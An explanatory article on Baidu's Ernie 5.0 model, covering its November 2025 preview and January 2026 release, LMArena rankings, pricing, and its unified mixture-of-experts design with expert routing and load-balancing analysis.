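# Baidu's Ernie 5.0: its January 2026 release, its design and its LMArena ranking

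## Baidu's Ernie models and the basic ideas

Ernie 5.0 is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model from the Chinese internet company Baidu. It can take in and produce text, images, video and audio. Baidu showed a preview in November 2025 and officially released the model in January 2026. By then one version, ERNIE-5.0-0110, was the highest-ranked Chinese model on the text leaderboard of LMArena (now called Arena), a website where people vote on AI answers without knowing which model wrote them.

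### The company

Baidu, based in Beijing, began in 2000 as a search engine. According to its *Company Overview*, it listed its shares on Nasdaq in 2005, took up AI in 2010 to help people find content online, and added a Hong Kong listing in 2021. Its core business has long been advertising, which is now shrinking. Morningstar's *Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver* (2026), a Dow Jones report on the quarter from July to September 2026, gives revenue of 30.81 billion yuan (about $4.6 billion), slightly less than a year earlier. According to the report, Baidu is spending heavily on AI, self-driving technology and chips as it looks for a way to replace the lost advertising.

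In its account of the same results, *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026), the Chinese business newspaper 中国商报 reported that advertising revenue fell 22% in a year to 11.9 billion yuan. That was about 48% of the revenue of Baidu's main business, down from 62% a year before. Baidu's AI businesses brought in 13.2 billion yuan, or about 53%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the categories overlap; advertising that Baidu sells through AI agents and digital presenters probably counts in both. Most of the AI revenue, 8.2 billion yuan, came from cloud infrastructure, the computing services that Baidu sells to other organizations. The main Baidu app lost about 104 million monthly users in a year and had 604 million in September 2026. Baidu's driverless taxi service had reached 30 cities by October, as 杨 reported in *百度Q3财报* (2026).

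### From Ernie Bot to Ernie 5.0

Ernie, short for Enhanced Representation through Knowledge Integration, is a series of AI models that Baidu has developed since 2019. Its Chinese name is Wenxin. Ernie Bot (Wenxin Yiyan) is the chatbot that runs on those models, much as ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The LMArena ranking concerns the model, but news reports often confuse the two. When Baidu released Ernie 5.0, for example, Zheng (2026), in *Baidu releases latest version of its Ernie chatbot*, reported it as a new version of the chatbot.

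Baidu presented Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, and at first let in only invited testers. The supposedly live demonstration turned out to be a recording, and Baidu's shares fell 10% that day. They rose 14% the next day, after analysts at two banks tried the bot and gave it good preliminary reviews.

From August 15, 2023, Chinese companies needed official approval to offer the public generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or pictures on request. Baidu was one of the first to get it, according to Engadget's *Baidu opens up its ERNIE generative AI to the public*. The company opened Ernie Bot to everyone on August 31, and its chairman, Robin Li, expected feedback from hundreds of millions of people to help improve the underlying model, according to TechNode (2023). Chinese generative AI apps must "adhere to the core values of socialism" and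 must not threaten national security, according to DW's *China*, published at the time. Journalists who tested the bot found that it refused questions about Xi Jinping and the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

Baidu started early but did not stay ahead. It released Ernie 4.0 in October 2023 and counted 300 million users by June 2024. But chatbots from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the start-up Moonshot AI overtook Ernie Bot in popularity, while software developers worldwide paid more attention to Alibaba's Qwen models and then to those of DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025, Baidu launched Ernie 4.5 and Ernie X1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. Baidu also made the chatbot free for all users, some weeks earlier than planned.

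With Ernie 4.5, Baidu let anyone download its Ernie models for the first time, as Alibaba and DeepSeek already did with theirs. The models became available on June 30, 2025, as Baidu had promised. TechNode (2025) listed ten Ernie 4.5 models of very different sizes under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use. The technology news site The Decoder called the change a major reversal and attributed it to pressure from DeepSeek.

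Baidu returned to a closed model with Ernie 5.0. Baidu (2025) announced it that November as "natively omni-modal", the company's term for a model that handles text, images, audio and video together. The preview had a lukewarm reception. The education company DeepLearning.AI wrote in *Baidu’s Multimodal Bids* that the long-awaited model seemed to fall short of expectations.

Baidu made Ernie 5.0 officially available on January 22, 2026. LMArena's text ranking of January 15 had put ERNIE-5.0-0110 at 1,460 points. The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0* reported that this was eighth place in the world and first among Chinese models, with Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 the next Chinese model. The result drew notice partly because Baidu had been early with a chatbot but had then lost its lead in China. The model's size also attracted attention. Baidu said it had 2.4 trillion parameters, and The Stack's *Baidu's 2.4 trillion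 param GPT rival goes GA, investors love it* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not disclosed parameter counts for their recent closed models. Baidu's share price rose on the announcement.

### What the model works on, and how it predicts

A model like Ernie 5.0 processes tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one, so "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". For images and sound, a token is a coded piece of the picture or recording. Developers use tokens to measure how much a model can handle at once. The November preview accepted up to 128,000 tokens and could produce up to 64,000, according to *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*. In English, 128,000 tokens is very roughly the length of a novel.

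Text, images, video and audio are modalities, or kinds of data. Many models accept several modalities but produce only one. For instance, a small Ernie 4.5 model that Baidu released in November 2025 accepts text, images and video but produces only text. Ernie 5.0 accepts and produces all four, which makes it omni-modal in Baidu's sense.

The model generates its output by autoregressive prediction, which means it predicts each token from the ones before it. A phone keyboard does something similar when a person builds a sentence by repeatedly accepting the suggested next word. If the text so far is "The kettle is", the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, perhaps 0.6 to "boiling" and 0.2 to "on", with the remainder spread over thousands of others. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The probability of a longer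 continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step, so if "boiling" has a probability of 0.6 and "over" then has 0.1, "boiling over" has a probability of 0.06.

This is the standard method for text. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) argues that most existing systems either use autoregressive prediction to understand several modalities but still mainly write text, or rely on separate components attached to a finished language model to make pictures or sound. Baidu trained Ernie 5.0 to predict image and audio tokens, in groups rather than one at a time, with the same network that predicts words.

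### Parameters and experts

The probabilities come from a long calculation, and the parameters are the adjustable numbers in it. A taxi fare is a calculation with two parameters, the flat charge and the price per kilometer. A passenger could work out both from a few old receipts and then predict the fare for a new trip. Training a model similarly means working out its parameters from examples, but on a vastly larger scale. The largest of the open Ernie 4.5 models has 424 billion parameters, and Baidu's figure for Ernie 5.0 is more than five times that. A higher count gives a model more capacity to store patterns, but it doesn't guarantee better answers and makes the model more expensive to train and run.

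A mixture of experts reduces the computation needed for each token by splitting much of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and using only a few of them at a time. Choosing the experts for a token is called routing, and the parameters used to process that token are its active parameters. Baidu says that less than 3% of Ernie 5.0's 2.4 trillion parameters are active for each token, which is fewer than 72 billion.

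Unlike a hospital specialist, who is appointed to a subject, an expert in a neural network develops any specialization during the network's training. Designers can still reserve some experts for particular modalities, as Baidu did in Ernie 4.5. In Ernie 5.0, all four modalities share one pool of experts.

### How training proceeds

Training has several stages, and the first, pre-training, is by far the broadest. The model predicts tokens across an enormous body of material, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make what actually comes next a little more probable. Baidu says the training data for Ernie 5.0 includes web pages in many languages, books, scientific publications and computer code, along with images, video and audio paired or interleaved with text. The text alone runs to trillions of tokens. Baidu mixed the modalities from the beginning, whereas other developers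 often train a language model first and add the other modalities later.

Pre-training alone teaches a model to continue documents. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to answer requests by imitating a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. Baidu used this stage to teach Ernie 5.0 to follow instructions and to reason at length before answering.

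In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying example replies. A scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Baidu calls its scoring system a verifier and applied it to reasoning, following instructions and agent tasks, in which the model carries out a series of actions. Scoring is easiest where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in arithmetic, and harder for a poem or a picture.

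### Checkpoints and open weights

Throughout this process, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Companies often release a series of checkpoints under one product name, and they can behave differently. The January 2026 score of 1,460 points is for ERNIE-5.0-0110. It is weak evidence of how well the November preview performs, and it does not carry over to whatever version Baidu's website offers later.

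Some companies release a checkpoint with open weights, meaning that they publish its parameters, also called weights, for others to download and run. Anyone who has downloaded the model can examine it, alter it and keep using it even if the company later withdraws it. Open weights do not by themselves reveal the training data. Baidu's last open release before January 2026 was Ernie-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking, a small model that answers only in text. In its name, "VL" stands for vision and language, "28B" for 28 billion parameters in total, and "A3B" for 3 billion active ones.

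Baidu published no weights for Ernie 5.0 at its January release, and people could use the model only through the company's website, according to The Decoder. Outsiders could test its answers but could not inspect the model to count its parameters or see how it used its experts, so the figures of 2.4 trillion and 3% rest on Baidu's own statements.

### Two ways of comparing models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in the same way for every model. ChartQA, for example, consists of questions about charts, and the score is the share of correct answers. In a blind vote, a person compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one without knowing which models wrote them.

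The two methods can give different results for the same model. In Baidu's own benchmark tests, the November preview of Ernie 5.0 matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at reading documents and charts. But according to *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, it trailed the leading models on LMArena and similar rankings, including the Chinese models Qwen3-Max, from Alibaba, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, from Moonshot AI.

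## How Ernie 5.0 went from preview to official release

People could use Ernie 5.0 for ten weeks before its official release. Baidu opened a preview on November 13, 2025, declared the preview over in mid-January 2026 and held a launch event on January 22. Several versions of the model appeared on LMArena during those months, and reporters used the word "release" for more than one of these events.

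### Six versions on LMArena

The earliest public trace of Ernie 5.0 is on LMArena, which is now called Arena. The website's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) has six entries for the model, the first from November 7, 2025, six days before Baidu unveiled it. The four digits at the end of each version's name look like a month and a day, so "1022" would stand for October 22 and "0110" for January 10.

| Version | Likely date in the name | Date of listing | Leaderboard |
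|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1022 | October 22 | November 7, 2025 | Text |
| ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1120 | November 20 | November 21, 2025 | Vision |
| ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1103 | November 3 | December 9, 2025 | Text |
| ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1203 | December 3 | December 22, 2025 | Text |
| ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1220 | December 20 | January 7, 2026 | Vision |
| ERNIE-5.0-0110 | January 10 | January 14, 2026 | Text |

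The vision leaderboard compares answers to requests that include a picture. Versions were not always listed in numerical order, and 1103 appeared 18 days after 1120. If the digits are dates, versions were listed between one and 36 days after the dates in their names.

A listing date in the log shows that a version existed by then, but it doesn't reliably show when Baidu finished the version or when the public could first use it. LMArena has to collect votes before it can calculate a score, and it sometimes starts while a model is still secret. Under a rule from September 2025, when a developer releases a model that LMArena has tested anonymously, LMArena labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

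The split between text and vision versions goes back to the unveiling. VentureBeat reported in November 2025 that Baidu had introduced two previews, a general one that balanced the modalities and ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1022, which Baidu had optimized for text. Someone who read about the text ranking of version 1022 and then tried the general preview may therefore have been using a model that was somewhat weaker at writing. ERNIE-5.0-0110, the version that made news in January, appears only on the text leaderboard.

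### The unveiling in November

Baidu presented Ernie 5.0 at Baidu World, its annual showcase, within hours of OpenAI's update of GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. It also showed new digital presenters, a no-code app builder, and several AI agents. Robin Li argued that applications should create 100 times as much value as foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build them. Baidu also quoted him as calling the speed of technological iteration "the only competitive moat". Baidu released a stream of new versions over the next two months, which fits that view.

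The preview opened the same day. The public could use it through Ernie Bot, and business customers through Qianfan, Baidu's cloud platform for AI models. Qianfan offers an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and receive answers. On the Ernie Bot website, VentureBeat's reporter had to select Ernie 5.0 from a menu of models, so visitors who didn't choose a model presumably got an older one.

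The preview had at least one serious bug. A developer who posts as Lisan al Gaib asked it to draw pictures in SVG, a format that describes images in code. The model kept calling tools (outside programs it can run during a task) even after explicit instructions to stop. Baidu's support account confirmed within hours that this was a known bug that certain wording could trigger every time, and advised users to rephrase their requests while the company worked on a fix.

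### Why the release has several dates

LMArena listed ERNIE-5.0-0110 on January 14, 2026. Baidu announced the next day that the preview was over, and the launch event in Shanghai followed on January 22.

Sources differ over which of these events counts as the release. Pandaily's *Baidu’s ERNIE 5.0 Preview Tops LMSYS Arena, Surpassing GPT-5.2* (2025), published on December 24, says that Ernie 5.0 came out in November, which is true in that anyone could use it from then on. Zheng and The Stack both reported the release as news on January 22, and online catalogues of AI models now give that date. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Baidu (2026) wrote that it had released "an updated version of ERNIE 5.0" in January, which implies that the November preview was the original release.

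Baidu's wording probably describes what happened to the software most accurately. The January model had a later checkpoint name than any of the previews, so it had presumably changed, but Baidu did not list the changes in its results. January 22 is the clearest date for the official release because Baidu presented the finished product that day.

Whether Ernie 5.0 came before or after its rivals also depends on which date is used. The November 13 preview came at almost the same time as GPT-5.1 and before Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which LMArena listed on November 18. By the official release on January 22, Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had all been on LMArena's text leaderboard for at least a month.

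### What Baidu said at the launch

Wu Tian, a Baidu vice-president, presented the model in Shanghai. Zheng's report of the event, in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, includes the company's account and praise from unnamed industry figures, but no independent test.

Wu's main technical claim was that Ernie 5.0 was trained jointly on all four modalities, whereas most other multimodal models use "late fusion." She also said the model runs more efficiently because only a small share of its parameters are active.

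Baidu claimed breakthroughs in multimodal understanding, coding and creative writing. In its example of creative writing, the model wrote an "asset restructuring plan" for Grand View Garden, the family estate in *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century Chinese novel about a wealthy family's decline. The plan combined modern business reasoning with the language of the novel. The example is reasonable evidence that the model can imitate a style, but Baidu picked it, so it doesn't show how well the model writes on an ordinary request.

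The company also said that 835 outside experts helped develop the model. They came from industries such as finance, healthcare, education and energy, and from academic subjects ranging from mathematics and biology to history and philosophy. According to Baidu, they contributed knowledge, judged the quality of answers and corrected professional details, which made the model more rigorous in its reasoning, more knowledgeable in specialist subjects, better at creative work and closer to the intended values.

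This is plausible, since developers commonly pay specialists to write example answers for supervised fine-tuning or to grade a model's attempts, and the tasks Baidu described sound similar. However, the number of experts alone is hard to interpret, because someone who graded answers for an afternoon would count the same as someone who worked on the model for a year. Baidu also gave no comparison of the model with and without the experts' help.

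### Where people could use it

Reports of the January release differ on where the model was available. The Decoder wrote that people could use it only on Baidu's Ernie website. Zheng wrote that individuals could use it through the official app and website, and companies and developers through Qianfan.

Zheng's version is almost certainly right. The Stack also reported that the model was available to both businesses and consumers, and the preview had been on Qianfan since November. LLM Reference's *ERNIE 5.0 on Baidu Qianfan*, an entry in an independent catalogue of AI models, lists the model there as both "ernie-5.0" and "ernie-5.0-thinking-preview". The Decoder may have meant only where ordinary readers could try the model, or it may have written before Baidu updated Qianfan.

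Consumers saw only a modest change in January. Access through the app may have been new, since VentureBeat had found the preview only on the website and on Qianfan. The website was already free to use during the preview, according to *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*.

Developers saw a new name on Qianfan, but the old one remained. Besides the two names in LLM Reference, AI/ML API, a company that resells access to AI models, offered a "Thinking Preview" and a "Thinking Latest" version. A "latest" name usually points to whatever version the model's developer currently considers best, so the model behind it can change without customers changing their software. None of these names contains "0110", so developers could not tell from the name which exact version LMArena had ranked.

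The release did not include a user count for Ernie 5.0. Baidu reported 202 million monthly users for Ernie Assistant in December 2025, and some coverage of the launch mentioned a similar figure. But Ernie Assistant is a feature inside the main Baidu app, according to KrASIA's *Baidu Q4 results show legacy declines offset by AI growth*, and the figure dates from the month before the official release, so it cannot measure how many people chose to use the new model.

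### Prices and limits

Baidu charges developers by the token. VentureBeat reported that the preview cost 6 yuan (about $0.85) per million input tokens and 24 yuan (about $3.40) per million output tokens. Ernie 5.0 cost seven and a half times as much as Ernie 4.5 Turbo, one of Baidu's cheaper models, and the same as one of Alibaba's Qwen3 coding models. It was still cheaper than the leading American models.

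Suppose a developer sends the model a 20,000-token contract and gets back a 1,000-token summary. At the prices VentureBeat reported, the input costs 0.12 yuan and the output 0.024 yuan, or about 2 US cents together. The same job would cost about 3.5 cents with GPT-5.1, 37.5 cents with Claude Opus 4.1 and less than 0.3 cents with Ernie 4.5 Turbo. Actual bills can be higher, because a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and providers usually charge for those as output.

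The official release does not seem to have changed the price. LLM Reference gives $0.89 and $3.54 per million tokens for the released model, about 4% to 5% more than VentureBeat's dollar figures. The difference is probably due to exchange rates, since the yuan rose over this period. Six yuan is worth $0.85 at a little over 7 yuan to the dollar and $0.89 at about 6.75.

Baidu may have charged more than these rates for long requests. A Chinese reseller's price page, *Baidu ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview API 接口、模型参数 & 代码示例*, lists 0.00625 yuan per 1,000 input tokens and 0.025 yuan per 1,000 output tokens for requests with up to 32,000 input tokens, and 0.0105 and 0.04 yuan for longer ones. Both of the lower rates are about 4% above those VentureBeat reported for Baidu, which looks like a fixed markup on Baidu's own prices. If so, Baidu probably also charged more for long inputs.

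The preview's limits of 128,000 input tokens and 64,000 output tokens also stayed the same. LLM Reference lists 128,000 and 65,536 for the released model, but 65,536 is just "64K" with K meaning 1,024, as it often does in computing. Developers who already used the preview therefore got a newer checkpoint in January on much the same terms.

### Which modalities people could use

Baidu announced that Ernie 5.0 could take in and produce text, images, audio and video, but the API it sold to developers supported less. ModelCompare's *ERNIE 5.0*, another catalogue entry, lists text, images and video as the API's inputs and only text as its output. The entry gives January 22 as the release date but uses the "thinking-preview" name, so it may describe the older of the two Qianfan models.

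A catalogue can contain mistakes, and AI/ML API's page describes all four modalities as native inputs and outputs of the model. But that description closely follows Baidu's announcement, and the same page files the model under "Chat". LMArena's log also supports ModelCompare's listing. LMArena has separate leaderboards for making images, editing images and making videos, and the log has no Ernie 5.0 entry for any of them. Models on the text and vision leaderboards both reply in writing. This is only supporting evidence, since a company may have many reasons to stay off a leaderboard.

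It is less clear which functions were available on Baidu's own app and website. Zheng wrote that the model "is designed to support" all four modalities as both input and output, which describes its design but not necessarily the functions Baidu had switched on. Neither Zheng nor VentureBeat reported generating images, audio or video with it. Baidu presented test results for image generation in November, so that function evidently worked internally. The safest reading is that Baidu built all four modalities into the model, but the service it sold to developers mainly accepted several kinds of data and returned text.

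### What Baidu held back

Baidu kept the model's weights private and did not release them later. In November 2026, Baidu's *ERNIE-5.5-Flash* page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, showed the company's collections of open models. They included Ernie 4.5, image and document models, and a smaller model from a later generation, but not Ernie 5.0.

Technical documentation was also missing at first. In November, Baidu showed slides of benchmark results without the full details or raw scores, as VentureBeat noted, and it did not disclose the training data or methods. The Decoder found no technical report or detailed documentation at the January release either.

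Baidu submitted the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, which has 438 authors, on February 4, 2026, 13 days after the launch event and almost 12 weeks after the preview opened. The report gave outsiders their first detailed description of the design. It covers the shared network, the method of training smaller models inside the large one, and the reinforcement learning that followed. Baidu also claims that, to its knowledge, Ernie 5.0 is the first publicly disclosed "production-scale" model with at least a trillion parameters to both understand and generate several modalities autoregressively.

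## The shared network and its experts

Baidu calls the design of Ernie 5.0 "unified" because all four modalities share one network and one pool of experts from the start of training.

### One network for four modalities

The usual alternative is late fusion, in which a developer attaches parts for other modalities to a finished language model. This saves work, but Baidu objects that the attached picture and sound generators use different training methods from the language model, which separates producing pictures from understanding them. Baidu also describes an "ability seesaw", in which improving one modality worsens performance in another.

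In Ernie 5.0, separate converters turn pictures and sound into tokens, which join the text tokens in one sequence. A recipe with photographs might become some words, then the tokens of a photograph, then more words. Because one network processes the whole sequence, it can use the photograph in every layer when it processes the later words. Baidu expects the model's grasp of meaning to keep generated pictures coherent, and practice at producing pictures to make it better at noticing detail.

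Some parts of the system are not unified in this sense. The converters are separate models, and Baidu separately trained another component to sharpen the pictures and video that the network produces.

A model trained from scratch also lacks the head start of a finished language model. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) measured that head start on small models that read images and text. A model trained from scratch needed fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed data to catch up at captioning images. It might need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text with images. A company that already trains on trillions of tokens can train on that much data.

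### Predicting a group of tokens

Baidu calls its training objective "next-group-of-tokens prediction". If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are successive groups in a sequence, the model learns the probability

P(g₁) × P(g₂ | g₁) × P(g₃ | g₁, g₂) × …

where the vertical bar means "given". In text each group is a single token, so this is the ordinary method. (Baidu also trains the model to predict several text tokens ahead, which improves quality and speeds up writing.) In an image, a group contains all the tokens for one resolution, and the model works from coarse to fine. Video adds a sequence of frames, and in audio a group contains several codes for the same brief moment.

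If a picture has 4 tokens at the coarsest resolution, 16 at the next and 64 at the finest, predicting them one at a time would take 84 steps. Predicting all the tokens at each resolution together would take three.

Baidu chose the method mainly for consistency, though. Many image generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it. Training a network on both diffusion and next-token prediction means reducing two different kinds of error, and Baidu argues that these can pull the network's parameters in conflicting directions.

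The conflict may be milder than Baidu suggests. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained single networks from scratch with next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images. With the same amount of computation, their combined mixture-of-experts model reached a text perplexity (lower is better) of 12.3, and a text-only one reached 12.0. Joint training reduced language ability only slightly, even with two objectives. Modalities can thus be trained together without Baidu's single objective, though it may still be simpler or work better at a larger scale.

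Training reduces the loss, a number that measures the error in the model's predictions. Although Ernie 5.0 has a single training objective, its losses for text, pictures and sound can differ greatly in size, so Baidu rescales them to the same range to keep any one modality from dominating.

### One token's path through an expert layer

Ernie 5.0 is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector in a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention first adds information from other tokens, and then the experts process the vector.

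Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe the standard calculation in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. The router keeps one vector for each expert. It compares the token's vector with each of these to get a score, and selects the K experts with the highest scores. Each selected expert transforms the token's vector, and the layer adds the results, weighted by the scores, to the original vector.

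Take a layer with four experts, A to D, of which two work on each token. The token is "bank" in a sentence about a river, and the scores are 0.80, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.10. The router selects A and B. If u is the token's vector on arrival, the vector that leaves the layer is

u + 0.80 × A(u) + 0.55 × B(u)

C and D do no work on this token. The next layer has its own experts and makes a new choice.

Ernie 5.0 activates 3% of its network for each token. The router chooses experts separately for every token, so a long answer can use much more of the network than the 3% The Decoder gave as the share used for any given query.

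### From separate experts to a shared pool

Ernie 4.5 had separate experts for text and images, and a rule sent each token to the experts for its own modality. Baidu's web page for the largest open model in that family, *ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B-Base-PT*, lists 64 text experts and 64 vision experts, with eight of each active. Baidu trained the text parameters first and added the vision experts in the last stage, so Ernie 4.5 resembled the late-fusion systems that Baidu now criticizes.

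| | Largest open Ernie 4.5 model | Ernie 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 424 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 47 billion | under 72 billion |
| Active share | 11% | under 3% |
| Experts | Separate groups for text and vision | One pool for all modalities |
| Order of training | Text first, vision last | All four modalities from the start |

Ernie 4.5 did not always fully separate its text and vision experts. For a smaller model with 28 billion parameters, Baidu lists two shared experts alongside the text and vision groups.

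In Ernie 5.0, the router receives a token's vector but no label for its modality. It can still treat modalities differently, because the vector for a patch of sky may look nothing like the vector for a word, but it has to learn to do so from the data.

Baidu says it made the change because a shared pool lets knowledge from one modality help another. Sharing also saves the designers from deciding how many experts each modality should get, which is harder with four modalities than with two. Baidu used separate experts in Ernie 4.5 to stop one modality from hindering another, but it now argues that sharing improves performance within single modalities. Both claims could be true of different models, but the technical report has no experiment that explains the reversal.

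### Keeping all the experts in use

Without correction, a router can keep selecting the same few experts. Experts that it selects more frequently get more training and improve, so it selects them even more. The other experts learn little, and the computers that hold the most-used ones become a bottleneck.

The older remedy adds a term to the loss that penalizes uneven use of the experts. According to Wang and colleagues, a weak penalty leaves the load uneven, while a strong one interferes with learning to predict tokens. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that the penalty can also conflict with specialization. This is a particular concern in a multimodal model, where some experts may work best if they concentrate on pictures or sound.

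Ernie 5.0 instead uses the method that Wang and colleagues proposed. Each expert has a bias, a small number that the router adds to that expert's score when choosing which experts to use. After each training batch, the software lowers the bias of experts that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of those that received fewer. The bias affects only the choice of experts, and the original scores still determine how much each selected expert contributes.

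In the "bank" example, suppose B has been overloaded and C underused for 300 batches in a row. Baidu changed the biases by 0.0001 per batch in the first stage of pre-training, so B's bias is now −0.03 and C's is +0.03. For selection, B scores 0.52 and C scores 0.53. The router now picks A and C, but C's result still gets its original weight of 0.50.

Wang and colleagues compared the two remedies on text models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With the penalty, the busiest expert in a layer of the smaller model received on average 72% more tokens than an equal share, compared with 4% more with the biases. The smaller model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, was also slightly better with the biases, at 9.50 rather than 9.56.

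Ernie 5.0 is hundreds of times larger, and Baidu still had some trouble balancing the load. It cut the step to 0.00001 in the later stages of pre-training to keep the load from swinging back and forth. Uneven routing also sometimes used up the computers' memory, especially early in training, so Baidu wrote software to move data elsewhere when this happened.

### How large the model is

The technical report describes Ernie 5.0 as a "trillion-parameter" model with less than 3% of its parameters active, but doesn't give an exact total. The figure of 2.4 trillion comes from Baidu's launch statements, which, as Zheng reported them, also include the 3% figure.

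The resulting 72 billion active parameters are an upper limit. If the true share were 2%, 48 billion parameters would be active, almost the same number as in the largest open Ernie 4.5 model. The total can't be calculated from Baidu's description of the architecture either, because it omits the number of layers and experts.

The 3% of parameters active for each token include attention and the other parts that work on every token, so nearly all of Ernie 5.0's parameters must belong to experts.

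The model's total size mainly determines how much memory it needs. At one byte per parameter, 2.4 trillion parameters take up 2.4 terabytes, which would fill 30 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the memory needed for computation. Baidu's example setup for the 424-billion-parameter Ernie 4.5 model uses 16 such processors.

The active size mainly determines the amount of arithmetic. A common approximation, which Shukor and colleagues use, is six operations per active parameter for each training token. For Ernie 5.0, that is at most 432 billion operations per token. A model of the same total size that used all its parameters for every token would need at least 33 times as many.

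Ernie 5.0 takes more resources to run than its active size alone would suggest, because its experts are spread over many processors and tokens have to travel between them. Baidu lists heavy communication between machines as one of the main difficulties of the design. When Baidu cut the number of experts per token to a quarter of the usual number in an experimental version, the model produced text only a little over 15% faster.

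Total size and active size both affect a model's ability. Tong and colleagues kept 16 experts active while raising the total from 32 to 1,008, reducing the active share from 50% to 1.6%. Text prediction and image generation both improved, although the computation per token stayed the same. This supports Baidu's choice to use a very large pool of experts and activate only a small share at a time. However, Shukor and colleagues found that the advantage of a mixture of experts over an ordinary network with the same active size shrank as the models grew.

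Outside estimates for recent closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic range from 200 billion to 1.8 trillion parameters, according to The Stack. Ernie 5.0 looks large by comparison, but its figure comes from Baidu itself, while the others are guesses.

### Which experts each modality uses

Baidu recorded where the router sent different kinds of tokens. Some experts processed tokens from all four modalities, while others processed mostly one. This specialization emerged without a rule assigning experts to modalities. The router concentrated image, video and audio tokens on fewer experts than it did text tokens.

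Experts in other models also specialize without being instructed to. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) examined Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that reads text and images. Text made up 5% or less of the work for 462 experts, and 60% to 65% for another large cluster. If the experts had no preference, text would make up about half of each expert's work.

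To measure how much modalities share experts, Baidu listed the 25% of experts that each modality used most in a layer. To compare two modalities, it divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. If a layer had 100 experts and two lists of 25 had 10 in common, the lists would cover 40 experts and the overlap would be 10/40, or 0.25. Two random lists would overlap by about 0.14, so a low positive value can be due to chance.

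Text overlapped most with audio. Its overlap with images and video grew in layers closer to the output. Baidu explains that early layers process features peculiar to each modality, such as edges in a picture, while later layers work more with meaning, which a picture and a sentence can share. This is plausible, and Tong and colleagues also found more experts that served both text and images in the later layers of their model. However, overlap shows only that two modalities use the same experts, not that either one benefits.

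Images and video shared many experts, as expected, since Baidu treats an image as a single-frame video. More surprisingly, understanding images and generating them used largely different experts, even though both tasks involve visual material. Baidu concludes that the task shapes specialization more than the modality does.

Tong and colleagues found the opposite. In their model, the experts used most for describing images were also used most for generating them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that their model encoded images the same way for both tasks, whereas Ernie 5.0 uses one encoding for understanding and another for generation, so its router receives different vectors from the start. The two teams also measured sharing differently.

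The low overlap weakens Baidu's argument that understanding and generation strengthen each other, at least in the experts. The two tasks still share attention, so they could help each other there.

Baidu also measured how evenly each modality used the experts, with a number called normalized entropy:

NE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_N log p_N) / log N

N is the number of experts, and each p is the share of tokens that goes to one of them. The result is 1 if all experts get equal shares and 0 if one expert gets everything. Suppose four experts get shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the numerator is 0.250 + 3 × 0.230, or about 0.940, and log 4 is 1.386. The normalized entropy is 0.940/1.386, or about 0.68, which means the load is fairly uneven but all four experts receive tokens.

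Evenness was consistently high for text in almost all layers, with a slight drop in the last one. For visual understanding, it was highest in the middle layers and lower at both ends. For visual generation and audio, it fell after the first layer, partly recovered and then fluctuated downward toward the output.

A modality can have low normalized entropy even when the balancing method works. With two experts and equal numbers of text and image tokens, one expert could take all the text and the other all the images. Both would carry the same load, yet the normalized entropy would be 0 for each modality. The biases even out the total load, which still allows this kind of division.

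Baidu found no severe routing imbalance in the first layer of Ernie 5.0. This could be useful to other designers, some of whom put ordinary layers without experts at the start of a network because they expect routing to be unstable there.

### Whether the shared design works better

Baidu says in its paper's introduction that ablations, which are tests that remove or change one part of a model, support the shared routing. But the paper's section on routing describes the behavior of a single model. Testing the claim would require comparing that model with one that had separate expert groups but the same data, computation, and total and active size. Testing late fusion would require a similar comparison. Baidu published neither, and good benchmark scores can't replace these comparisons because they also reflect the model's size and data.

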